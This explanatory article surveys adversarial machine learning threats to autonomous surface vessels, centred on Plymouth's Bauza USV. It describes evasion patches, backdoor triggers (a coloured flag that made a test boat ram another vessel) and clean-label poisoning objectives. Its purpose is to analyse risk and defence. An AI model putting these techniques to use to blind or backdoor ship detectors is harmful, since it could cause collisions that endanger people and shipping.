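# Adversarial machine learning threats to autonomous surface vessels and other mission-critical AI systems

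## What an autonomous vessel's AI does and how it can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning, which some researchers call adversarial AI, is the study of deliberate attacks on trained models and of defences against them. A trained model learns its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so an attacker who changes those examples, or the finished model's input, can cause a wrong answer even when the code has no faults. The consequences are gravest in mission-critical AI, whose failure can cause loss of life, major damage or the failure of an essential task. Hospitals, power grids and cars use such systems, and so do autonomous surface vessels, which are crewless boats or ships that software steers for all or part of a voyage. Navies call them uncrewed surface vessels (USVs). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping,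 calls the larger ones maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS).

A vessel without a crew needs a substitute for the lookout on the bridge. A common one is an object detector, a model that marks each object in an image with a box, a class such as "boat" or "buoy", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The harm an attacker can do by corrupting these outputs depends on how the vessel uses them, which varies by design.

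### From the camera to the steering

The University of Plymouth operates the Bauza, an experimental Royal Navy USV. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) describes how the boat works and reports a series of attempted attacks on its software. The boat is diesel-electric and carries probes that measure sound, temperature and pressure in the water to support anti-submarine warfare. People usually steer it over the Starlink satellite network from a remote operations centre on shore or on another ship.

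Satellite links fail, sometimes often and for long periods. A boat that loses contact with its operator can stop its engines and drift with wind and tide, or it can continue and risk a collision. The Bauza has what its developers call a dropout protection module, a program that takes control when the link fails. The operator usually switches it on soon after launch. While the link holds, the module only draws boxes and confidence scores over the forward camera's picture to help the operator steer.

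The camera delivers 60 frames a second, and the software prepares each frame and passes it to the detector. At the time of the study, no step checked the frames for tampering. The detector is a version of YOLOv8, an open-source design from the company Ultralytics, which the module's developers trained further on marine pictures they had taken themselves or collected from the web. It produces a list of candidate objects, each with a box, class and score, and the software discards every candidate that scores below 0.3. A boat in one of the study's pictures scores 0.82, well above this threshold, while a vessel in another picture, with rain, waves and awkward light, scores only 0.57.

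Whatever remains on the list counts as a contact, the general term for anything that a camera, radar or other receiver reports as an object near the vessel. The result goes to the flight computer, the onboard autopilot. With no contacts the boat continues its mission. With one or more it goes into "loiter mode" and stops travelling until the operations centre reconnects. If s₁ to sₙ are the confidence scores of the candidates in a frame, the whole rule fits on one line:

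*stop if the largest of s₁, …, sₙ is at least 0.3; otherwise continue.*

This rule uses neither the class nor the position of the box, so a wrong label does no harm while the module is in control. Tam's *Securing our oceans* shows an example in which a manipulated image led a detector to label a warship as a person. The Bauza would stop for either. A false contact, where the detector marks a boat that does not exist, delays the vessel, because it sits still until the link returns. If the detector misses an object, the list is empty and the boat carries on, and the two collide if the object lies on its course. Since the link is down, nobody ashore can see the picture and correct the error.

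This ranking of errors follows from the Bauza's rule and would not hold for every vessel. An attacker gains more from a wrong label when a vessel's software distinguishes more finely between objects. Walter and colleagues point out that a later version of the software might ignore seabirds, in which case an attacker could cause a collision by getting it to classify an oil tanker as a bird. Labels also matter to any vessel that follows the international collision regulations, under which a ship using its engine normally gives way to one that is sailing or fishing.

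The Bauza's crude rule also makes objects harder to hide. To keep the Bauza moving, an attacker has to push every candidate in the frame below the 0.3 threshold, and a second, untouched boat anywhere in view would still make it stop. The attacker also has to keep the object hidden across many frames, each lasting about 17 milliseconds, from the point where the detector would normally pick it up until the Bauza is too close to stop. A lower threshold would make hiding harder still but cause more halts for glare and breaking waves. However, an attacker who could also jam the satellite link would not need to wait for it to fail by chance.

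### Other sensors and the degrees of autonomy

A human crew would not rely on one camera. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) lists what officers on a bridge consult: electronic charts, radar, the Automatic Identification System (AIS), voice radio, and their own eyes and ears. A model with a single input has only a small part of that information, and an attacker needs to falsify only that input.

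Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. It gives an object's distance and direction, even in darkness or fog, but does not identify it. Ships use AIS to broadcast their identity, position and size by radio. International rules require it on all passenger ships, on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, and on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages. Many fishing boats and yachts fall below these limits, so there may be vessels ahead that AIS does not show. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, let a vessel calculate its own position from the timing of satellite signals. Ships broadcast the position from these same GNSS receivers over AIS, so a GNSS error can also mislead other vessels about where a ship is.

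Attackers can jam these radio systems by drowning out the real signals, or spoof them by sending false signals that a sensor accepts as real. Spoofing may go unnoticed, whereas a jammed receiver usually shows that something is wrong.

How much this matters depends on whether people or software control the ship. The usual scale is the four degrees of autonomy in IMO's *Autonomous shipping*. At degree one, seafarers on board run the ship with the help of automated systems. At degree two, people control the ship from elsewhere, but seafarers on board can take over. At degree three, the ship is controlled remotely with no seafarers on board. At degree four, the ship's own operating system makes the decisions. Walter and colleagues place the Bauza between degrees three and four because people steer it until the link fails, and then software takes over. In their 2025 study, they still treat degree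 four as theoretical because many legal and technical obstacles remain.

IMO created the degrees of autonomy for a review of its existing rules, and its new safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, does not use them. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument for cargo ships. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), instead uses "modes of operation", which specify for each function of a ship whether it is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board. One ship may have an autonomous lookout and remotely operated engines. Modes suit the analysis of attacks better than a single degree for the whole vessel, because deceiving the detector matters most where its output directly controls the steering.

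The Bauza's loiter mode corresponds to what the Code calls a "fallback state", a predefined condition that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its approved operating limits. Under the Code, loss of the link can be a reason to enter a fallback state. The Code does not cover the Bauza, because it excludes warships and other government vessels in non-commercial service. When the Bauza loses its link, it enters loiter mode only if the detector also reports a contact, so the safe response depends on the component that an attacker would try to deceive.

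### Four kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current reference for the field's vocabulary. It covers generative AI, which produces text or images, separately from predictive AI, which assigns labels or values to data, as a ship detector does. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Four of its attack types cover most of what researchers have considered for vessels.

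*Evasion* changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. For the Bauza, the attacker looks for a change δ to an image x such that every confidence score for x + δ falls below 0.3. The change can be a faint pattern spread over all the pixels, which requires access to the image data, or an adversarial patch, which is a pattern that the attacker prints or pastes onto a physical object.

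In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker makes the model faulty before the vessel goes to sea, either by inserting or altering training data or by tampering directly with the model's parameters. The fault may be general, so that the detector performs badly on everything, or it may be a backdoor, which shows only when a chosen trigger appears, so the detector still passes ordinary tests. Backdoors are unusual because the attacker needs to control both the training data and what the model receives later, as Vassilev and colleagues note. For an autonomous vessel, this means corrupting the data ashore and then displaying the trigger in front of the boat.

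*Model extraction* and *model inversion* steal information and do not directly affect the vessel's steering. In extraction, the attacker recovers details of the model, such as its structure or parameters, typically by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. In inversion, which the NIST taxonomy calls data reconstruction, the attacker reconstructs the model's training data. Walter and colleagues assessed both attacks for the Bauza without testing them and judged the risk small, because the training pictures contain nothing sensitive and a comparable model is cheap to build. Extraction could still help an attacker prepare an evasion attack by providing a copy of the model to practise on.

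NIST also sorts attacks by whether they aim to break a system's availability, violate its integrity by forcing wrong outputs, or compromise privacy. These terms describe the AI system and can mislead when applied to the ship. For example, a false contact violates the detector's integrity, but the Bauza loses availability because the boat stops working until someone reconnects.

### What the attacker knows and where the attack lands

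An attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals in an open-box attack and none in a closed-box attack. NIST calls these white-box and black-box attacks. An open-box attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output and change the image accordingly. A closed-box attacker has two main options. The first is to query the model repeatedly and learn from its outputs, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The second is to train a substitute model and develop an attack against it, which often works on the original model too.

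The Bauza fits fairly well into gray-box, the middle category of the NIST taxonomy. The YOLOv8 design is public, but the developers' trained parameters and training images are not. Querying the model is hard because its scores go only to the operations centre, and during a link failure they do not leave the boat at all. An observer can see only whether the boat stops, so each approach gives one yes-or-no answer, which is very slow compared with querying an internet service. A practical attacker would more likely build a substitute model.

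However, someone who wants the Bauza to hit another ship does not have to attack the detector. Breaking into the flight computer, seizing the satellite link or feeding the boat a false position might work just as well. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on the platforms that run AI as traditional cybersecurity and leave them out of their taxonomy. The 2025 study by Walter and colleagues similarly distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which includes the model and the processing before and after it. The distinction is useful, but real attacks cross it. For example, an intruder can attack the model by breaking into a developer's computer and altering the training images. False AIS messages do not exploit any weakness in machine learning, but they can corrupt the decisions of a system that relies on them. An attacker who already controls the boat's computer has little use for a subtle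 change to the camera image, since there are simpler ways to steer the boat.

### Grades of evidence

Evidence for such attacks can be sorted into three grades. In a digital test, researchers apply the attack to stored data, for example by pasting a pattern into a photograph. In a physical test, they use a real object in front of a real sensor. Recorded use means that a real adversary carried out the attack.

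An attack can succeed in a digital test and fail in a physical one. A printed pattern has to work at changing distances and angles, in different light, and despite the camera's limits. At sea there are also reflections, spray and other vessels in the frame. The Plymouth experiments, whose results come later, included both digital and physical tests. The team added its ship-hiding patch to the image digitally, but showed its backdoor trigger, a multicoloured flag, to a boat on the water.

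Recorded attacks are the strongest evidence that a threat is real, but they may use cruder methods than those in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues cite the identity service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up pictures and videos of others, and in some cases used deepfakes. Vassilev and colleagues also report that investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these examples by cropping, masking or blurring images, without the optimisation common in academic papers.

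A grade records where an attack worked but gives little indication of how hard it was to get that far. The Plymouth team tested the Bauza's software with its owners' agreement and had access to the training data from the start. An outsider would have to break in or get an insider's help to reach the same data.

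## Why a laboratory threat is now treated as a practical one

Walter and colleagues conclude their study of the Bauza by writing that attacks on AI used to seem somewhat theoretical because few real systems used AI and researchers knew little about the dangers those systems faced. They add that people now use AI for many more purposes, can access it more easily and depend on it for mission-critical work.

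These changes give an attacker more targets and more to gain, but they don't show that anyone has attacked a model. As evidence of actual attacks, Walter and colleagues cite a survey of people who work with AI and the case of Tay, an early Microsoft chatbot that attackers manipulated through its continuous learning.

### More vessels at sea and on order

The US Navy provides the clearest figures on use. Its fleet of small USVs grew from four to nearly 400 during 2025, according to a rear admiral quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*, and the Navy expects about 45% of its surface force to be uncrewed by 2045. Medium USVs are much rarer. *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific* (Stassis, 2026) reported roughly four in April 2026. A Navy captain expected more than 30 in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, along with thousands of small ones. The Navy's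 May 2026 shipbuilding plan includes 47 medium vessels through fiscal year 2031, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Plans 47 MUSV Drone Ships Through 2031 for Indo-Pacific*. In September the Navy signed agreements for 30. Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) reports that three builders will supply ten each at an average of $40 million, and that the first should arrive before the end of fiscal year 2027.

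Apart from the small boats, most of this fleet does not exist yet, but it has funding. At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator put Congress's investment in uncrewed maritime systems at $5 billion, including $3.6 billion for surface vessels. The same senator said that builders still did not know what the Navy wanted from them.

The evidence for commercial vessels consists of examples. Marine Technology News' *Autonomous Vehicles Solve (and Create) Problems for Ports* describes a craft that scans the port of Gulfport, Mississippi, twice a week, and quotes an analyst who sees the fastest uptake in large ports such as Rotterdam, Hamburg and Singapore. Merchant shipping is moving more cautiously. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry has shifted its attention from unsupervised ships to ships that people supervise from on board or ashore. Kei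 is a vice president of ABS, an organisation that sets technical standards for ships.

Fleet sizes overstate the number of vessels that an attacker could endanger by deceiving a detector, because they include boats that a distant operator steers. The tests that preceded the September agreements are better evidence of the risk because, according to Naval Today, they examined how well each vessel perceived its surroundings and whether it could navigate by the international collision regulations on its own. On a vessel that navigates this way, a wrong label could change the course, which it could not do on the Bauza. Large orders also make an attack reusable. If ten vessels from one builder run the same detector, a pattern that hides a ship from one of them would probably hide it from the other nine.

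### The same detectors for developers and attackers

The Bauza's developers started from a YOLO model that anyone can download. An attacker can train the same model further on pictures of ships from the web and practise attacks on this copy. The attacker knows everything about the copy, and many published attacks require such knowledge. These are called open-box attacks, and they made up 52% of the attacks recorded in the research that *FRAME* (2025) analysed.

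A pattern that hides a ship from a copy of a vessel's detector is useful only if it also works on the detector itself. Researchers call this transfer, and they measure it by designing a pattern on one model and testing it on others that were not used to design it.

Researchers now routinely test whether a patch made on one model also works against others. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that patches made on one YOLO version also worked against other versions and against Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. Those patches hid pedestrians, which is a different problem from hiding a ship at long range in bad weather. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) used the same procedure on radar images of ships, designing the patch on one YOLO model and testing it on five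 others. The test was digital and used 100 images.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) comes closest to the situation at sea. It considers an attacker who puts a patch on a USV's hull so that detectors miss the craft or classify it as something harmless. The patch is developed on two YOLO models, and a third detector of another type stands in for the unknown target. The study does not count a miss as a success if the detector also misses the craft without the patch, because rain or fog could otherwise make a useless patch look effective.

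An attacker's copy of a model may not match the original, and Walter and colleagues expect attacks to be harder to build without the Bauza's own training pictures. Published success rates can also overstate how well attacks work. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examined reports that closed-box attacks on image classifiers succeed more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacks worked less well against commercial cloud services, which the study attributes to common mistakes in the earlier experiments. The study concerns attackers who query an online service, so it does not refute the results on transfer, but it is a reason to distrust any success rate that researchers measured only on their own stand-in for the target.

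### When links and satellite signals fail

Some boats stop when the link to shore fails. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen Navy USVs adrift off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). In tests four months earlier, Starlink had struggled to carry all the data needed to control several boats and flying drones.

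The August outage showed how much the boats depended on people ashore, because no model took over when the connection broke. It also showed why a navy would want one to, since boats that stop whenever they lose the link are of little use against an enemy who can jam it. To keep moving without the link, the boats need software to decide whether the way ahead is clear, as it does on the Bauza.

If a vessel's satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver is unreliable, the AIS positions of nearby ships may be too. Radar would help, but a naval vessel may keep it switched off because its pulses reveal the vessel's position. Ocean News & Technology's *All Eyes on the Water* describes software that uses ordinary and infrared cameras instead. Models on board detect and identify objects, locate them and track their movement. The article promotes a particular product, so its description of such software as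 "foundational" is a seller's judgement. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and rough seas make the cameras less effective, and it recommends checking their detections against any other sensor that still works.

An attacker can cause this dependence deliberately. Walter and colleagues describe an attack that first disables the other sensors, so that the vessel relies too heavily on the one that remains, and then deceives that sensor. Whether this works depends on how the software weights the data from each sensor.

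Software can also cause a collision without any attacker. Reuters reporter Jeans described a Navy test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. If someone had caused such a failure deliberately, it might have looked much the same from the support boats.

### What organisations say when asked about attacks

Surveys of organisations that use machine learning have this difficulty too. The early ones mostly measured preparedness. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that most lacked the means to protect their systems or to detect and respond to attacks.

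Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) went on to ask about incidents. Their survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, is the one Walter and colleagues cite. It covered 139 practitioners, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and direct messages in online communities, so the sample is not random. Twenty-four participants (17.3%) said they had experienced a "circumvention" of AI-based workflows, products or systems.

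Nine of the 24 gave too little detail to interpret, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power. Grosse and colleagues classify the remaining five replies, 3.6% of the sample, as adversarial machine learning. Two of the five concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third described job applicants gaming a recruitment system, and a fourth wrote vaguely of systems retrained to give false outputs. The fifth and most detailed reply came from someone whose partner company employed people to label training data. Fearing that automation would replace them, the workers stalled or sabotaged the labelling, which is a form of poisoning that required no technical skill.

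Eleven survey respondents dismissed evasion because an attacker could not reach the data their model receives, and seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. The argument about motive might also apply to a vessel, but the one about access does not, because a vessel's camera records whatever is in front of it, including anything deliberately displayed on another boat.

More recent figures are higher but measure something else. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) reports that 97% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for their AI. A year later, IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) put the share reporting such a breach above 20%. The sample for the second report was 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach of some kind between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One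 in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*. The 20% is therefore a share of breached organisations and should not be applied to everyone who uses AI.

Intruders can breach an AI application without deceiving a model, and the missing access controls suggest that many simply gained unauthorised access. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, which covers IBM's 2025 findings, describes evasion attacks as rare but potentially very harmful, and notes that four in five organisations were assessing the risk. The "one in four" in IBM's 2026 headline refers to criminals' own use of AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware.

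Surveys could also miss attacks, because respondents cannot report what they never noticed. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) maintains that attacks on machine learning happen much more often than many practitioners realise. This is plausible, since a company that does not monitor its model for manipulation is unlikely to notice any. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes newer interviews with industry professionals, but it explores their concerns and security practices and does not count incidents.

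### The case that attackers use simpler means

Grosse presented survey results at a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, and several participants from industry responded that real attackers guess. The discussion led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Many academic attacks rely on gradients, which measure how much a slight change to each pixel would change the model's output. The paper argues that actual attackers "use simple tactics" and that practitioners have therefore had little reason to prioritise defences against academic attacks.

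Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been uncertain about. The 100 cropped, masked and blurred pages in the NIST taxonomy come from this work. Most of the uncertain cases, however, were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the deliberate tricks had been known for decades.

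They also looked at Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. The verdict draws on several layers and arrives with a delay, so an attacker learns little from it. Defeating one model in isolation is therefore not enough to defeat a system like this.

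Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that an attacker who has a choice will take the route that requires less money and effort, which researchers usually measure by the number of queries. They studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a closed-box phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. But the winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the query counts don't show how long people worked. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars and none measured human effort.

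The sceptics answer the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)", which leaves it open. Their view persists in at least some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to models that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders cannot see inside these models and have no ready way to query them, so the practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. However, the paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases and adds no search of its own.

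### How far the replies succeed

An attacker can work without gradients by making random changes to an input, keeping the best and repeating. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point in reply to sceptics, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) notes that such searches are often enough to break a defence. The Plymouth team made its ship-hiding patch this way, using an evolutionary algorithm that needed only a detector's outputs. Evasion also includes simple tricks that need no mathematics, such as cropping a picture on a fraudulent web page to get it past a detector.

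The argument from cost is harder to meet. Suppose that success is worth *V* to the attacker, that deceiving the model costs *c*ₘ and succeeds with probability *p*ₘ, and that the best simple alternative, such as jamming or an ordinary break-in, costs *c*ₛ and succeeds with probability *p*ₛ. Deceiving the model is the better choice only if

*c*ₘ − *c*ₛ < (*p*ₘ − *p*ₛ) × *V*.

Attacking the detector makes sense only if the extra cost is smaller than the extra chance of success multiplied by the prize, *V*, so a large prize is not enough. Walter and colleagues imagine an attacker who causes a collision at a port entrance or in a narrow channel, and compare it with the grounding of the Ever Given in the Suez Canal, which they say disrupted about $54 billion of trade. That makes *V* very large. But if a false GNSS position would cause the same collision just as reliably and at lower cost, the attacker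 has no reason to attack the detector.

The three changes that Walter and colleagues describe affect different terms. Wider use raises *V* for every kind of attack. Easier access to models lowers *c*ₘ, which favours attacks on the model, although AI tools that find software flaws may also be making break-ins easier. Greater dependence raises *p*ₘ, because a deceived detector is more likely to lead to a collision when nobody can overrule it. Greater dependence can also raise *p*ₛ, because a jammer can easily disable a boat that stops when its link fails.

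The sceptics' picture fits some vessels less well than it fits a spam filter. The Bauza has one detector, no check on its input and none of Facebook's layers, so deceiving the model largely means deceiving the system. The attacker may also have different priorities. A spammer needs thousands of cheap successes, while a hostile state might want just one and might pay more for a method that passes for an accident. For such an attacker the two routes have different values of *V*, so the inequality no longer settles which one it would choose.

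People who call the threat practical may mean that an attack works, that it would be worth the effort, or that someone has used it. There is direct evidence from sea for the first. In an earlier Plymouth study, *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and colleagues (2023) found that several attacks worked against real autonomous vessels, although their effects differed from those in the laboratory. Whether an attack would be worth the effort depends on the vessel and the attacker's other options, and nobody has published the costs needed to judge this.

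Neither the incident search by Apruzzese and colleagues nor the replies to Grosse and colleagues include an attack on a vessel's model. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the incident database relies on public reports, which navies have good reason not to supply, and the practitioners who reported the vehicle errors could not be sure what had caused them. But the possibility of unreported attacks is not evidence that they are happening.

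*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute and its Information-technology Promotion Agency, describes eleven types of attack for developers and policymakers and explains the damage each can do. The guide treats the attacks as something to design against, however often they now occur. There is a practical argument for doing the same with vessels. The US Navy is now ordering boats that will enter service from 2027, and a builder can add a second sensor or a check on the camera's input more easily before delivery than after.

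## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Poisoning makes a detector faulty before the builder installs it, so checking the camera's input is of little use. The attacks researchers have designed are more precise and harder to notice than the sabotaged labelling in the survey by Grosse and colleagues.

### How the attack uses the developer's own training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its loss as small as possible. The loss, L, measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. An attacker who can add or alter some images knows that the developer will minimise the loss on whatever the dataset contains. Walter and colleagues define poisoning as an optimisation problem, which has two levels. Let D be the developer's clean data, P the poisoned images with their labels, and T the images on which the attacker wants the finished model to fail. The attacker's task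 is then to

*choose P to maximise L(T, θₚ), where θₚ is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).*

The inner part is ordinary training, which the developer carries out in good faith. The outer part is the attacker's choice of P. Finding an exact solution takes a great deal of computation, because the attacker would have to retrain the model to evaluate each candidate for P. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection*, give a version that uses second derivatives of the loss to estimate how the trained parameters would change if a poisoned image changed slightly. Practical attacks take shortcuts because the full table of these derivatives has one row and one column for every parameter, which means a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

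The main types of poisoning differ in what T contains. In untargeted poisoning, T contains everything the model might encounter, and the attacker may just swap labels at random. Walter and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 3% of the data reduced accuracy by 11%. A developer would probably notice such a loss on the validation images, which are kept out of training to check the model. In targeted poisoning, T is a single class or even a single scene, and the attacker tries to leave the model's other answers unchanged. For a backdoor, T contains images with the trigger, and the attacker maximises the chance that the trigger works.

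Clean-label poisoning hides a targeted attack or a backdoor by altering training images but leaving their labels correct. A person who inspects the data sees, for example, pictures of ferries labeled as ferries. This matters for the Bauza because its developers collected some of their pictures from the web and let no third party label them. An outsider who posted doctored pictures online might get them into the training set, but could not choose their labels.

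A backdoored detector can fail in more ways than a backdoored image classifier. *ODPure* (2026), which proposes a defence for such detectors, distinguishes triggers that give an object the wrong class, triggers that make it disappear and triggers that produce a false object in an empty part of the image. The Plymouth team used a backdoor that changed the class to cause a collision, even though a wrong class should have no effect on the Bauza, whose rule ignores it.

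### The Bauza backdoor trial

Walter and colleagues added a multicoloured mark to training pictures of vessels and changed the pictures' labels from "vessel" to a separate class for the trigger. They describe this class as undetected, apparently because the software did not treat it as a contact. That would explain why a wrong label defeated a rule even though the rule ignores labels.

The team simulated an attack by an insider or intruder with access to a development computer. A program altered the stored training files, and most of the antivirus products the team tried did not recognise it as harmful. An intruder with this much access might instead have replaced the finished model or other software, but altering the training pictures causes the developer to build the fault into the model.

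Testing a poisoned detector on a heavy boat would have been dangerous in a busy port, so the team used Yellow Tin, a much smaller USV with a copy of the Bauza's model. Yellow Tin appeared to work normally until another vessel with the trigger pattern on its flag came into the camera's view. The detector immediately misclassified that vessel, even from a significant distance, and Yellow Tin ran into it.

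The team tried patterns ranging from rainbow colours to marine camouflage, and sizes from an A4 sheet to a two-by-one-metre PVC sheet. Brighter patterns and larger patches worked over longer distances. The position of the sun was one of the most important factors, and the detector picked up the trigger more steadily when the light was behind the moving boat. Salt on the camera housing and drops of water made the trigger less effective, but they also made ordinary detection worse, so bad conditions are doubtful protection.

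This was a physical test on a boat at sea, which is rare in poisoning research. It shows that the backdoor can work but gives little idea of how reliably, because Walter and colleagues describe the effects of size, light and weather but leave measuring them to later work. A person also kept control of the throttle in high-risk tests, so the trial is better evidence about the detector than about how a boat would behave with nobody in control.

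Ordinary validation missed the fault for two reasons. On normal pictures of ships, which do not contain the trigger, the poisoned detector performed much as a clean one would. The program had also altered the validation and test data, so when the detector assigned a marked vessel to the trigger class, its answer matched the altered label and counted as correct. Testing on more pictures from the same altered store would have raised the developers' confidence without revealing the fault. At sea, a comparison with radar might have exposed the error, since a coloured flag does not remove a ship's echo.

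Walter and colleagues also describe a reverse form of the attack that requires no flag. If every picture of a class carries the mark in the training, validation and test data, the detector may learn to depend on it. The model then scores well in tests ashore but performs poorly at sea, where real ships lack the mark.

Results on traffic signs better show how dependable such backdoors are. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained four types of detector on poisoned pictures of signs, then tested them on photographs of signs with a physical trigger attached. One of the four was YOLOv5, an earlier relative of the Bauza's model. When the poison was meant to change a sign's class, YOLOv5 reported the attacker's class for about 82% of signs. When it was meant to make signs disappear, methods that altered only the data succeeded for 36% to 51% of signs, compared with 66% when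 the attacker also controlled the training process. The Plymouth team in effect made a ship disappear by changing its class to one that the software ignored, so they relied on the more dependable kind of backdoor.

Even this kind of attack can fail, because detectors often report one object under both the new class and the old. YOLOv5 still found the original class for about 22% of the signs with a real trigger. On the Bauza, a single detection of "vessel" above the 0.3 threshold would stop the boat, so a trigger that works on most frames could still fail during a long approach.

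A backdoor can also survive further training. Dunnett and colleagues continued training their backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean pictures, and in most cases the backdoors planted by their own method still hid more than 40% of the marked signs from the detectors. A developer who trains a downloaded model on a few clean pictures of ships therefore cannot assume that this has removed any backdoor.

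### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

Clean-label attacks often use a shortcut based on features, the list of numbers into which a neural network converts an image before it chooses a class. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to take a certain boat for a ferry. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture of a ferry, *b*, and a picture of the boat, *t*. If *f* stands for the conversion into features, the poisoned picture is the *x* that minimises

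*‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².*

The first term makes the features of *x* resemble those of the boat. The second keeps *x* looking like the original ferry, and β sets the balance between them. A person sees a ferry and labels it correctly. During training, the model learns to associate the boat's features with the label "ferry", and later classifies the boat as a ferry.

Lee and Lee imagine pirates using this method. The pirates film an approach to a ship in advance, make a poisoned image for each frame, and publish the images as a trustworthy dataset. A developer trains a collision-avoidance system on the dataset, and when the pirates later approach in a similar place, the system mistakes their boat for a ferry.

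To test the idea, Lee and Lee used a dataset with about 178,000 labelled objects in seven classes, only 3,431 of them ferries. A modest number of poisoned pictures makes up a large share of a class this small. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, was 0.858 on the test data, but the detector misclassified the boat in all 168 frames of one video clip. In a second clip, 528 frames long, it misclassified none and missed the object in two.

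A targeted attack should produce this contrast, which shows why a good overall score is weak evidence of safety. But consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so the 168 errors are closer to one success than to 168 separate ones. The test was also digital. Real pirates would have to reproduce the filmed approach closely enough for the features to match, despite different light, waves and distance. The attack also wouldn't help them against the Bauza, which stops for either.

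Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, applied a related method to the Singapore Maritime Dataset and a YOLOv5 detector. They grouped similar objects, found the areas of each image that most influenced the model and altered those areas slightly. They report that accuracy on rafts fell from 0.886 to 0.643 after poisoning, while accuracy on boats, kayaks and ferries changed by no more than 0.02. They also report that the detector labelled 36.1% of rafts as boats.

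These figures are hard to rely on. Rafts are not among the seven classes in the paper's description of the dataset. An accuracy of 0.643 means the detector got 35.7% of rafts wrong, so it could not have labelled 36.1% of them as boats if both figures refer to the same test. The accuracy on boats before poisoning is 0.942 in one table and 0.984 in another. Ingle and colleagues also mix poisoning with evasion (changing the images that a finished model receives), so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the training data. Lee and Lee's study is narrow, but its result is clear, and it remains the better evidence that clean-label poisoning can affect a ship detector.

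### What a poison detector finds and misses

Walter and colleagues trained a neural network to find poisoned images in a dataset. When tested on poisoned data it had not seen before, the network found 71% of the poisoned images (a recall of 0.71), and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned (a precision of 0.88).

If a dataset contains 100 poisoned pictures, a recall of 0.71 means the network finds 71 and misses 29. A precision of 0.88 means those 71 are 88% of the pictures it flags, so it flags about 81 (71 ÷ 0.88), of which about 10 are clean.

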